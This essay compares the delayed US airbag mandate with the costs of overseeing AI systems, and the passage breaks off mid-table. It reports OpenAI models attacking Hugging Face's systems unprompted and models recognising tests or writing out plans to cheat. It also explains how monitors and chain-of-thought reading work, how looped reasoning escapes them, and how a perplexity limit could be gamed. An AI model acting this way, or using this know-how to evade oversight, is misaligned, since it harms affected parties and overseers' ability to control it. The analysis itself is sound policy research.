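Airbags began killing people almost as soon as they became common. NHTSA's investigators confirmed the first such death in 1991 and the first death of a child in 1993. NHTSA estimated that by the end of 2008, frontal airbags had killed more than 290 people in minor to moderate crashes. The count excludes deaths in severe crashes, where it's hard to tell whether the airbag or the crash caused the death.

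About 68 percent of the dead were passengers, and more than 90 percent of those passengers were children and infants, which works out to close to 180 children. Most of these children were unbelted or in rear-facing child seats, which put a baby's head right next to the airbag. The other victims were mainly drivers, often short women or older people who sat close to the steering wheel. Over 80 percent of all victims were unbelted or wrongly restrained.

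Many of these crashes were the kind that people normally survive. According to Mueller, an airbag typically goes off for an unbelted person in a crash equivalent to hitting a wall at 10 to 12 mph. Often, the driver braked hard, an unbelted child slid forward against the dashboard, and the car then hit something at a modest speed. The airbag inflated into the child's head or chest. Engineers had seen this in their laboratories between 1969 and 1972.

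The balance of benefit and harm was very different on the two sides of the car:

| | Lives saved, 1987 to mid-2008 | Deaths caused, 1990–2008 | Saved per death caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22,126 | about 95 | about 240 |
| Front passengers | 4,896 | about 195 | about 25 |

The figures for lives saved are NHTSA's, and the figures for deaths caused are calculated from its percentages. Even 25 lives saved for each death caused is a good ratio for a safety device, but the people saved and the people killed tended to come from different groups. NHTSA's estimate that airbags cut front passengers' deaths in frontal crashes by 32 percent applies only to people aged 13 and over. For small children, the early passenger airbag probably did more harm than good.

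### Why the bags were so forceful

Until 1997, a carmaker had to show that its car could protect an unbelted dummy in a 30 mph crash into a wall. The dummy was the size of an average man, weighed about 75 kg, and sat in a normal position.

A seat belt starts slowing its wearer early in a crash and takes much of the load. Without one, the airbag and knee padding must stop the occupant in the little space left, so the bag had to be large, fast and stiff enough to stop an adult man.

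A force that slows a 75 kg man at 30 g would push a 20 kg child away at more than 110 g. The test used only a man-sized dummy in a normal position, so it could not detect this danger to children or the danger to anyone close to the bag.

This test made sense when hardly anyone wore seat belts. By 1994 most people in front seats wore them, but carmakers were still designing airbags for an unbelted man.

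Carmakers share some of the blame with the regulators. The rule did not require them to continue the work on gentler bags that General Motors had reported in 1972, but companies that knew about the danger could have continued it anyway.

### Weaker bags, then smarter ones

NHTSA warned parents in 1991 about putting child seats in front of airbags. The agency did not ask the public how carmakers might change the bags until November 1995, and it did not change the test until March 1997. Carmakers sold millions of passenger airbags between the warning and the new test.

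The 1997 change let a carmaker test its airbags on a sled instead of crashing a car into a wall. The sled slows down more gradually, so a weaker bag can pass. NHTSA predicted that carmakers would cut the power of their bags by 20 to 35 percent. In the redesigned bags of 1998 and 1999 models, the peak pressure was 13 to 16 percent lower, and the pressure rose 24 to 30 percent more slowly. Some companies also made the bags smaller, set them further back, or added tethers to shorten their reach.

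Deaths fell sharply, but weaker bags were only part of the reason, because parents were also moving their children to the back seat. A campaign by NHTSA, carmakers, insurers and safety groups had begun urging them to in 1996. That year, 78 percent of parents thought the front seat of a car with a passenger airbag was safe for a child of eight or under, and by 2002 only 18 percent did. NHTSA compared where children sat with how many of them airbags killed:

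| Age | In the front seat, 1995 | In the front seat, 2001 | Fall in airbag deaths, 1995–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 26% | 8% | About two thirds |
| 4–7 | 33% | 19% | About half |
| 8–12 | 39% | 35% | Only a little |

The redesign must have prevented a good many deaths too, even though the change in seating alone seems to account for the last column. The number of vehicles with passenger airbags grew severalfold in those six years. If the bags had stayed as dangerous as before, deaths should have risen, at least among the older children, who mostly kept sitting where they had before.

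The advanced airbag rule of 12 May 2000 then required carmakers to test with dummies of different sizes, including small women and children, with and without belts. Most met the rule with seat sensors that switch the passenger bag off, or make it inflate with less force, for a child or a small adult. The rule took effect in stages from the 2003 model year and covered all new light vehicles by September 2007. Hollowell, who once directed vehicle safety research at NHTSA, records that in 2006 the agency also raised the speed of the test with a belted small-woman dummy from 30 to 35 mph.

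By the end of 2008, NHTSA's investigators had confirmed no child deaths from airbags in low or moderate speed crashes of vehicles certified to the new rule. In vehicles of model year 2004 or later, they had confirmed the deaths of two drivers and one adult passenger. Nationwide, they confirmed two airbag deaths in 2007 and one in 2008, and the agency stopped publishing regular counts. It's hard to divide the credit precisely between the new rule and the warnings, since owners of the newest cars had also heard the most warnings.

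NHTSA maintains that the changes preserved the airbag's protection for adults. The agency was judging its own policy, but the newer estimates of lives saved support its claim, since they show no sign that airbags stopped working when they became gentler.

### Takata

The Takata failures were different because they could harm people who were sitting correctly with their belts on. Takata, a Japanese supplier, filled many of its inflators with a propellant based on ammonium nitrate. After years of heat and humidity, the propellant breaks down and burns too fast. The metal inflator can then explode and throw fragments at the car's occupants.

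About 67 million Takata airbags are under recall in the United States, in vehicles from 19 manufacturers. NHTSA has confirmed 28 deaths there from the airbags' inflators and knows of at least 400 alleged injuries. When the agency announced the cause of the failures in May 2016, it had linked ten deaths to them. Carmakers could not get tens of millions of replacements at once, so they repaired the oldest cars in the hottest places first.

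Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Honda and Toyota announced recalls of another 1.6 million vehicles with Takata inflators. These inflators contain a drying agent, unlike the ones behind the known deaths, and none of them has ruptured. Tests and simulations had shown early signs of degradation, and NHTSA described the recalls as "proactive". It said other carmakers were still testing their inflators.

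A defect in one supplier's part could spread this far because every new car needed airbags and many carmakers bought them from that supplier. Testing even tens of thousands of new inflators wouldn't have revealed the problem, since new ones worked. Carmakers who asked for years of road experience in the 1970s were partly right, although a trial of a few thousand cars probably wouldn't have revealed it either. For most owners the airbag was still worth having. NHTSA advises against disabling even a recalled one, because it is much more likely to protect than to explode.

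(Inflators can also fail in this way without Takata's involvement. Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026) reports 11 American deaths from Chinese-made replacement inflators that NHTSA has banned.)

### What did the delay cost?

Suppose Congress or NHTSA had required airbags much earlier, and airbags had then spread through the cars on the road at the same slow pace as they eventually did. Driver's airbags were in 27 percent of vehicles in mid-1995 and an estimated 82 percent in 2009. If the pace is the same either way, it affects when the extra deaths from the delay occurred but not their total, which is the number of years lost multiplied by the lives a fully equipped fleet would save in a year.

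About half of new cars had a driver's airbag by the 1992 model year. A requirement for all 1976 models would have come 16 years earlier. The phase-in that Adams planned for 1982 to 1984 would have come about 9 years earlier, if it had required airbags. But compact cars may not have been ready for airbags until 1986, only 6 years before 1992. If compacts made up half of sales, the average gap drops to 11 years for the 1976 requirement and 7.5 years for the Adams phase-in.

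NHTSA's 1981 figures imply that 36,000 people a year would die in front seats if no one wore belts. At 1981 belt use, the number is about 34,000, so the measured 11 percent reduction in deaths from airbags would save 3,800 lives a year. A low estimate is 2,200, based on the 58 percent belt use of 1994 and counting only drivers, who made up three quarters of front-seat deaths.

A mandate for 1976 models would therefore have saved between 24,000 and 61,000 more lives than the actual one did, and a mandate phased in from 1982 would have saved between 16,000 and 34,000 more. These estimates exclude light trucks and injuries, and they rest on the optimistic assumption that airbags of the 1970s would have worked as well as those of the 1990s.

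Two things count on the other side. The first is children. In 1996 and 1997, airbags killed about 80 children per 100 million vehicle-years, presumably counting only vehicles with passenger airbags. Suppose carmakers had built dangerous passenger bags for five model years before fixing them, and each car had lasted ten years. With 100 million cars on the road, those bags would have killed about 400 children. In the 1970s, far more children rode unbelted in the front, so the rate could easily have been four times as high, which makes 1,600. (The adults whom airbags killed need no separate subtraction, because they already lower the measured 11 percent.)

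Airbags would still have saved far more people than they killed, but these deaths might have ended the programme. Congress had already banned the interlock because it annoyed drivers. A device required by the government that killed hundreds of children would probably not have survived in 1979, when few people had yet heard of anyone it had saved.

Belt laws affect the total much more. The rise in belt use from 14 to 42 percent between 1984 and 1987 saved about 4,500 lives a year, if the people who started buckling up were as likely to crash as everyone else. They were probably more careful than those who still refused, so the true figure may be closer to half that. An early airbag mandate would have removed the carmakers' motive for funding the campaign behind those laws. States might have passed belt laws anyway, perhaps one to five years later.

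| | Airbags in all 1976 models | Airbags phased in from 1982 |
|---|---|---|
| Lives airbags would have saved | 24,000 to 61,000 | 16,000 to 34,000 |
| Children killed by early passenger bags | 400 to 1,600 | 400 to 1,600 |
| Lives lost through later belt laws | 2,300 to 23,000 | 2,300 to 23,000 |
| Net cost of the delay | about 0 to 58,000 | about −8,000 to 31,000 |

The middle of the range is about 29,000 lives for the earlier mandate and 12,000 for the later one. The first figure is very likely above zero, since only the worst assumption in every row would cancel it out. The second is much less certain. Someone who thinks the airbag dispute brought belt laws forward by five years could reasonably conclude that the 1981 rescission caused few deaths on balance, or even saved some lives, though nobody involved intended this.

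The second column also describes a stricter rule than the one Peck rescinded. Under his rescinded rule, most cars would probably have had automatic belts rather than airbags, but those belts could have saved many lives too. Each 10-point increase in the percentage of people wearing belts saved about 1,600 lives a year, so if automatic belts had raised use by 20 points five years sooner, they would have saved about 16,000 lives over that period.

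Requiring airbags only for drivers would have avoided nearly all the deaths of children and kept about three quarters of the benefit. The extension that Ford won in 1987 delayed passenger airbags until the early 1990s, which probably saved some children's lives.

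## What do AI oversight methods cost, and do developers resist them?

AI developers now face a choice much like the one carmakers faced in the 1970s. They can use computing power, time and staff to check what their systems do, or to make them more capable. Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published accounts in 2026 of what they had given up for some of their safety work.

Scalable oversight means methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. For example, if an AI system writes a large program overnight, a person who reads every line may still miss something important. Some researchers define the term more narrowly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines it as the problem of supervising systems more intelligent than humans. But people may also need help supervising a system that is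 no more intelligent than they are, because it can produce more work than they have time to read.

### Debate, critique and written reasoning

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Training can reward each model for exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

The debate experiments are mildly encouraging. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19, about which many already had firm opinions. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 percent overall, while advice from a single AI model lowered it by 1.3 percent. In the October 2026 experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges went from 41.3 percent correct before the debate to 57.6 percent after it, a large gain that still left more than two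 in five answers wrong. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related subtopics, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, had a p-value of 1.0 and so is no evidence of a real effect. When weaker AI models did the judging, the results ranged from significant improvements to declines.

AI judges matter because human ones are slow and expensive. If a person earning $60 an hour takes ten minutes to judge a debate, each judgement costs $10, and the 100,000 that a training run might need would cost $1 million. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies weak judges that score a stronger model's answers during training, and reaches a more favorable conclusion about them. The two papers used debate for different purposes, so they don't flatly contradict each other. The same paper cites 2025 work by Engels and colleagues, who compared four oversight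 games. Debate did best at a given gap in strength between overseer and system, but every method succeeded less often as the system grew stronger.

So debate is still research, and researchers have the least evidence for it in the case where people would need it most.

AI-assisted critique is simpler. One model looks for flaws in another's work, and a person only has to judge the criticisms. The most ambitious version is also at the research stage. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) describes the research group Transluce's plan to train an "oversight assistant" that would help people test, for example, whether a model has an objective it wouldn't disclose if asked.

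OpenAI already uses AI models for related work. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's reasoning models can find unexpected failures by studying how users respond. The company's internal monitoring system, described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026), includes an AI reviewer, an AI investigator, and people who respond to what they find.

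The same system monitors written reasoning, and developers have taken this method further than any other. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. When a model cheats on a task, it often writes its plan outright in these notes, according to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). A second AI system that reads the notes may therefore catch misbehaviour that would be hard to spot from actions alone. OpenAI uses this monitoring in its research and products. Its *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's current methods.

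### Computing power

In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, without being told to. OpenAI then extended its monitoring, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the most useful public figure on what that monitoring costs.

The rule now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) On 7 August OpenAI decided that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and began to require monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools. Detectors that use little compute check the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators,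 which are slower and use more compute, to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.

OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than training it. The percentage applies only to monitored inference, so if that made up 40 percent of the company's computing, monitoring would add 8 percent to the total. OpenAI also warned that the overhead varies a good deal between workloads.

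The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a spokesperson told The Register the 20% figure reflects internal research. In September, OpenAI also added monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for this but gives no number.

Costs like this can fall. The best-documented example is Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's replies to block requests that break a written set of rules. They are a safeguard against misuse, not a form of scalable oversight, which checks whether the model itself is behaving as it should.

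*Exstill* (2026), which reviews how developers screen their traffic, gives the main results. In Anthropic's evaluation, the first version cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attempts to get round the model's rules from 86 to 4.4 percent. The costs of both versions are in this table, next to OpenAI's figure:

| System | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | About 20% | Extra computing, as a share of the inference it monitors |
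| Anthropic's first classifiers, 2025 | 23.7% | Extra inference |
| Anthropic's first classifiers, 2025 | 0.38 points | Rise in the share of real traffic that the model refused |
| Anthropic's later classifiers, 2026 | About 1% | Extra computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| Anthropic's later classifiers, 2026 | 0.05% | Harmless queries refused in a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic |

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated the 23.7 percent cost from the number of tokens each classifier would read and write across 1,000 random Claude.ai exchanges. The two refusal figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a rise in refusals of every kind and the other counts only refusals of harmless queries.

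Computing overhead fell about 24-fold between the two versions, largely because the part that needs the most computing ran less often. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design in which a small probe first checks activity that the model produces anyway, and only suspicious exchanges go to a separate classifier. This combination was more robust than the separate classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computing. The separate classifier accounts for nearly all of the remaining overhead, so it presumably ran on only about one exchange in 100.

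OpenAI's 20 percent may not fall as fast, because its system already runs detectors that use little compute first and so has probably made the easiest saving. Its investigators also have to follow a whole sequence of actions, which can be far longer than one question and answer.

### Delay and staff time

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the delay was mainly to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) more securely and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

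He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is fair if he's right about the gap, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports another self-imposed delay, an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on more capable models.

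Outsiders can't easily tell how much the six-week pause set Anthropic back. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter called Archimedes asked whether it was "safety-washing". Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a false claim this public would probably lead someone to blow the whistle. That makes an invented pause unlikely, but a real one could still have set Anthropic back very little if it came at a convenient time. The time went to security and alignment, so the pause shows what Anthropic would give up for safety, but it doesn't tell us what scalable oversight costs.

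OpenAI's delays are more closely tied to oversight. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing new kinds of failure. An OpenAI employee wrote that the company had taken down a "well loved system" for more testing "at expense to internal acceleration". In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision but thought it was bad that this counted as good news.

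In August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and widen its monitoring. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause, and OpenAI said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. This requires skilled people on call, and every false alarm takes them away from other work. OpenAI also mentions "substantial engineering work" on security but doesn't say how many people did it or how long it took.

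### The price of readable reasoning

A developer may also have to accept a worse or more expensive model to keep it easy to oversee. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used the term "monitorability tax" for the performance a developer gives up by not training directly on a model's written reasoning, to keep that reasoning useful to monitors.

The design of the model can create a similar drawback. Kahn (2026) explains in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* that Astra partly uses a looped transformer. An ordinary reasoning model writes out a step as text, reads it back and continues. In a looped transformer, one block of the network processes its own output several times before any text appears, so people cannot read some of the reasoning.

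Studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing. If that held for the largest models, a developer that gave up looping entirely would need two to ten times as much computing for the same performance. The 20 percent for monitoring looks small by comparison.

OpenAI gave up some of the possible efficiency gain. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues said they had limited the use of looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Kahn gives no figure for the efficiency gained or given up.

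Pachocki also argued that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to such design changes. Two months later, Pachocki (2026) and a team at OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study that partly supports his argument. The team found that models that are better at predicting text can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. But they also found that some design changes have the same effect, as the critics had feared. They concluded that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. If so, developers that want to keep reasoning readable will probably have to give up more to do it.

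### Why hasn't a developer adopted a method?

A developer may seem not to be using an oversight method for at least four reasons: the method doesn't work yet, it works but costs too much, the developer is using it without having said so, or the developer has refused to use it. Outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason applies, as they did when Ford said in 1986 that it didn't have enough engineers to develop passenger airbags in time.

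Debate is not yet ready to be used in products. A company that leaves it out today is in roughly the same position as Ford in 1957, when nobody had a gas source fast enough to fill an airbag.

In both examples of oversight methods that may have cost too much, OpenAI limited the method's use but didn't abandon it. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner model reasons about whether content breaks a policy. According to *Exstill*, this takes so much time and computing that smaller classifiers choose what it assesses. Before August 2026, OpenAI also monitored its own models selectively, concentrating on the work it considered riskiest. It didn't give cost as the reason, though cost is a natural guess given an overhead of around 20 percent.

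OpenAI also monitored its internal coding agents, AI systems that write software for its staff, before it told the public much about the monitoring. By the time the company published *How we monitor internal coding agents*, the monitor had flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, along with other behaviour. This was quiet adoption only in a weak sense, since OpenAI did publish an account. But anyone who had judged the company by its publications a few months earlier would have underestimated what it was doing.

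Astra's design is the closest case to a refusal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the reports were true, OpenAI had apparently crossed one of the industry's few "redlines". Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, called the design "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had reconstructed the Hugging Face attack partly by reading the models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, was more worried about other developers. He told Pachocki that they might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

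OpenAI held back on looping and was paying for monitors, in its research at the time and soon afterwards in its product, so "refusal" is too strong a word for what it did. However, it did accept less readable reasoning to get some of the saving. Kahn notes a second commercial advantage of hidden reasoning, which makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on Astra's output. Kokotajlo's worry seems the most serious of the three, because a competitor that cared less about legibility could use more looping and sell a cheaper model.

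### Do developers spend enough?

Developers argue that safety measures hurt them most when they adopt them alone. A company that gives up a fifth of its monitored computing falls behind its competitors unless they do the same. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for alignment work without "sacrificing commercial advantage". A company can sincerely want a requirement that applies to everyone and still do less on its own than the requirement would demand. In November, Amodei added that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

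Mowshowitz (2026) accepts part of this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes had little choice. But he calls the standard it sets for the industry "woefully inadequate".

Much of their disagreement is about what a careful company achieves by staying in the race. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the LessWrong post, gave a simple argument for staying. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when the careful company gets there first and only 60 percent when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. That follows only if the company's presence doesn't change how fast the others go. Mowshowitz thinks it does, because a leader that races induces its competitors to race. The argument would fail if that pressure lowered the 80 percent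 below what the odds would have been without the company.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A leading company may well gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead. That is a good reason to want outside checks on what developers say, though it doesn't show how much Anthropic spends on safety.

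To test directly whether AI companies underinvest in oversight, an outsider would need to know what share of each company's computing and staff goes to oversight, and how much safety would improve if the company spent more. Neither can be determined from OpenAI's 20 percent or Anthropic's six weeks.

The critics' best evidence is the timing of OpenAI's changes. The company announced much wider monitoring of its training within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, so it could apparently have monitored far more beforehand. Its monitoring in July fell short of the standard it adopted in August. OpenAI could reply that the danger became clear only as its models improved. Astra's hacking ability was new, but The Next Web notes that Astra was not involved in the attack. Hugging Face also had no say in how much OpenAI spent on monitoring.

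## Would the forces that ended the airbag delay work on AI developers?

Several writers have compared car safety with AI safety and drawn different lessons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts at the governor's request, uses seat belts as an example of a rule that carmakers fought and later accepted with little trouble. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, the federal government required belts in 1968, and 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them in 1984. The experts warn that, with AI, society has "just a fraction of the time".

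*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026) covers airbags and stresses that carmakers called every requirement premature. But it says airbags were viable in the 1950s, when nobody could inflate one fast enough, and so makes the companies look more obstructive than they were. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies Ralph Nader's critique of carmakers to AI developers and argues that safety depends on the whole system in which people use a model. R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* takes the opposite side, arguing that campaigners who tried to slow down driverless cars in 2017 were wrong to think this would make the public safer, because such cars are now far safer than human drivers.

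Comparing AI oversight to seat belts slightly understates its drawbacks. As the California experts point out, a seat belt doesn't stop a car from working. But an AI developer may have to accept a less efficient model to keep the model's reasoning readable. The airbag is a closer match because it was expensive and could hurt people.

The airbag delay ended through some mixture of a usable crash test, insurers who paid for injuries, a rule the government could not quietly drop, a cheap alternative that made the rule easier to accept, and companies that found they could sell safety. AI has at least a partial counterpart to each.

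### A test that gives the same answer twice

Carmakers won a delay in 1972 because two laboratories could follow the same specification and build different dummies. Some AI safety tests have a similar flaw. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) took 160 harmful requests from a standard safety test and wrote 20 versions of each, changing only details such as formatting and capital letters. When they gave all the versions to 11 models, most models' safety scores varied by at least 5 percent across versions, and one model's varied by 20 percent.

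The models were fairly small and most are now old, so the figures may not apply to today's leading models. But a test whose result depends on capital letters would not have satisfied the judges of 1972. The same researchers criticize the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI for using words like "robust" and "reliable" without defining them.

They think crash tests are better because engineers understand the physics, so a car that protects its occupants at 100 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed. This is only partly true. Airbags that protected a man-sized dummy at 30 mph killed children in much gentler crashes. The test missed this danger because it didn't include a dummy of a child leaning on the dashboard.

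In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more precise measurement for AI. As Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, developers would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, backed the proposal on 30 November. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

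Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

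This would be more repeatable than the 1972 dummy if everyone used the same text, but at the moment they don't. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI tested its 13 models on text from its own codebase. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that an outside party could fairly easily assemble a shared set of texts. If so, this flaw can be fixed, as the dummy's was in eight months.

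Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a harder problem on 4 December, which is that loss misses everything a model learns after pretraining. In his figures, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

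Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

A developer could also use a subtler trick, altering a model so that it always puts 10 percent of its probability on a meaningless token. The probability of every real token would fall by a tenth, and log-perplexity would rise by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. Cotra and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity has been falling by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. If that figure uses natural logarithms and is measured per token, the trick would hide about eight months of progress. Users would lose nothing, because the software could skip the meaningless token.

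An auditor who could inspect the model would spot that trick at once. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and to run extra training that might bring out hidden abilities. They admit it may still be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company could have honest reasons to change how it splits text into tokens. They still favour a limit, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance.

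Kaplan is right that loss alone would make a poor limit. But Pachocki had also proposed other measurements, so the two disagree less than it might seem. Kaplan adds overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

A larger difference is that Standard 208 measured what happened to a dummy in a crash, while perplexity measures what a model can do. A limit on perplexity is more like a speed limit that stays in force until cars have better restraints, and someone still has to test the restraints. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

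An auditor could test oversight by planting known misbehaviour in the records of an AI agent's work and counting how much of it the monitor catches. If the monitor catches all of 300 planted cases, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than 1 percent of cases of that kind. But real misbehaviour may look different from the planted kind. If the auditor instead tries to provoke misbehaviour in a live model, the model may behave well because it recognises the test, a problem that crash tests don't have. The California experts cite evidence that models can often recognise tests.

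### Who pays when AI does harm?

Car insurers paid for crash injuries whether or not a car had an airbag, and they could not stop paying without giving up their main business. This gave them a reason to fund research and to sue the government when it dropped the rule.

With AI, many insurers are limiting what they pay for. Since January 2026, ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered forms that remove generative AI from general liability policies, which many businesses rely on when they injure someone or damage property. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that brokers are urging businesses to check whether they still have cover. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of such exclusions in force, and no product from insurers in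 the regular state-licensed market to replace the lost cover. By September the exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

Other policies don't mention AI at all, which leaves insurers and customers to argue about coverage after a loss. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a market that is split on whether to cover AI and has no clear standard. The head of the insurance broker Marsh said that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

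An insurer that has excluded a loss has no financial reason to prevent it. If exclusions keep spreading, AI oversight may never have an insurer pushing for it as State Farm pushed for airbags. The exclusions could still help indirectly, because most of the policies belong to businesses that use AI. A business that has to bear its own losses has more reason to ask developers how they monitor their models.

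Specialists such as Munich Re and Armilla do insure against AI failures. A specialist that inspected a developer's monitoring before setting a price would do something car insurers rarely managed. But nobody has a record of claims for the worst things AI might do, so the specialist would face the same problem State Farm had with airbag discounts.

Courts can also make developers pay. The California experts note that when a new technology has no law of its own, courts often oversee it by applying existing rules on injury and contracts. Like people who sued over missing airbags, someone who sued over missing oversight would have difficulty proving that it would have prevented the harm. This is probably even harder to prove for a monitor than for an airbag, since engineers can reconstruct a crash fairly well.

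European law is becoming more favourable to injured people. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI, as a product, and its rules cover new products from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so it wouldn't help a company whose computers an AI agent had attacked. The European Commission dropped its plan for a separate AI liability law in 2025.

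In the United States, much depends on whether federal law preempts state law. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't block an injury suit by itself, because only a valid federal law or regulation can preempt state law. If a federal agency later let developers choose between oversight methods, they would probably argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that a jury could not hold them liable for their choice. After *Williamson*, that argument should work only if the agency had an important reason for wanting a mix of methods. Congress could still block state claims outright. The California experts cite tobacco as a warning, because weak federal rules overrode stronger state efforts.

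The threat of lawsuits is also weakest for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If a failure would do $10 trillion of damage and the developer is worth $1 trillion, liability gives the developer at most a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent it.

### The White House Accord

The Supreme Court's 1983 ruling protected the passive restraint rule because it was a formal rule, which the government could not withdraw without a good explanation. The main federal arrangement for AI oversight has no such protection. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026. It contained four commitments and no dates. The White House announced dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

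| What each company has promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
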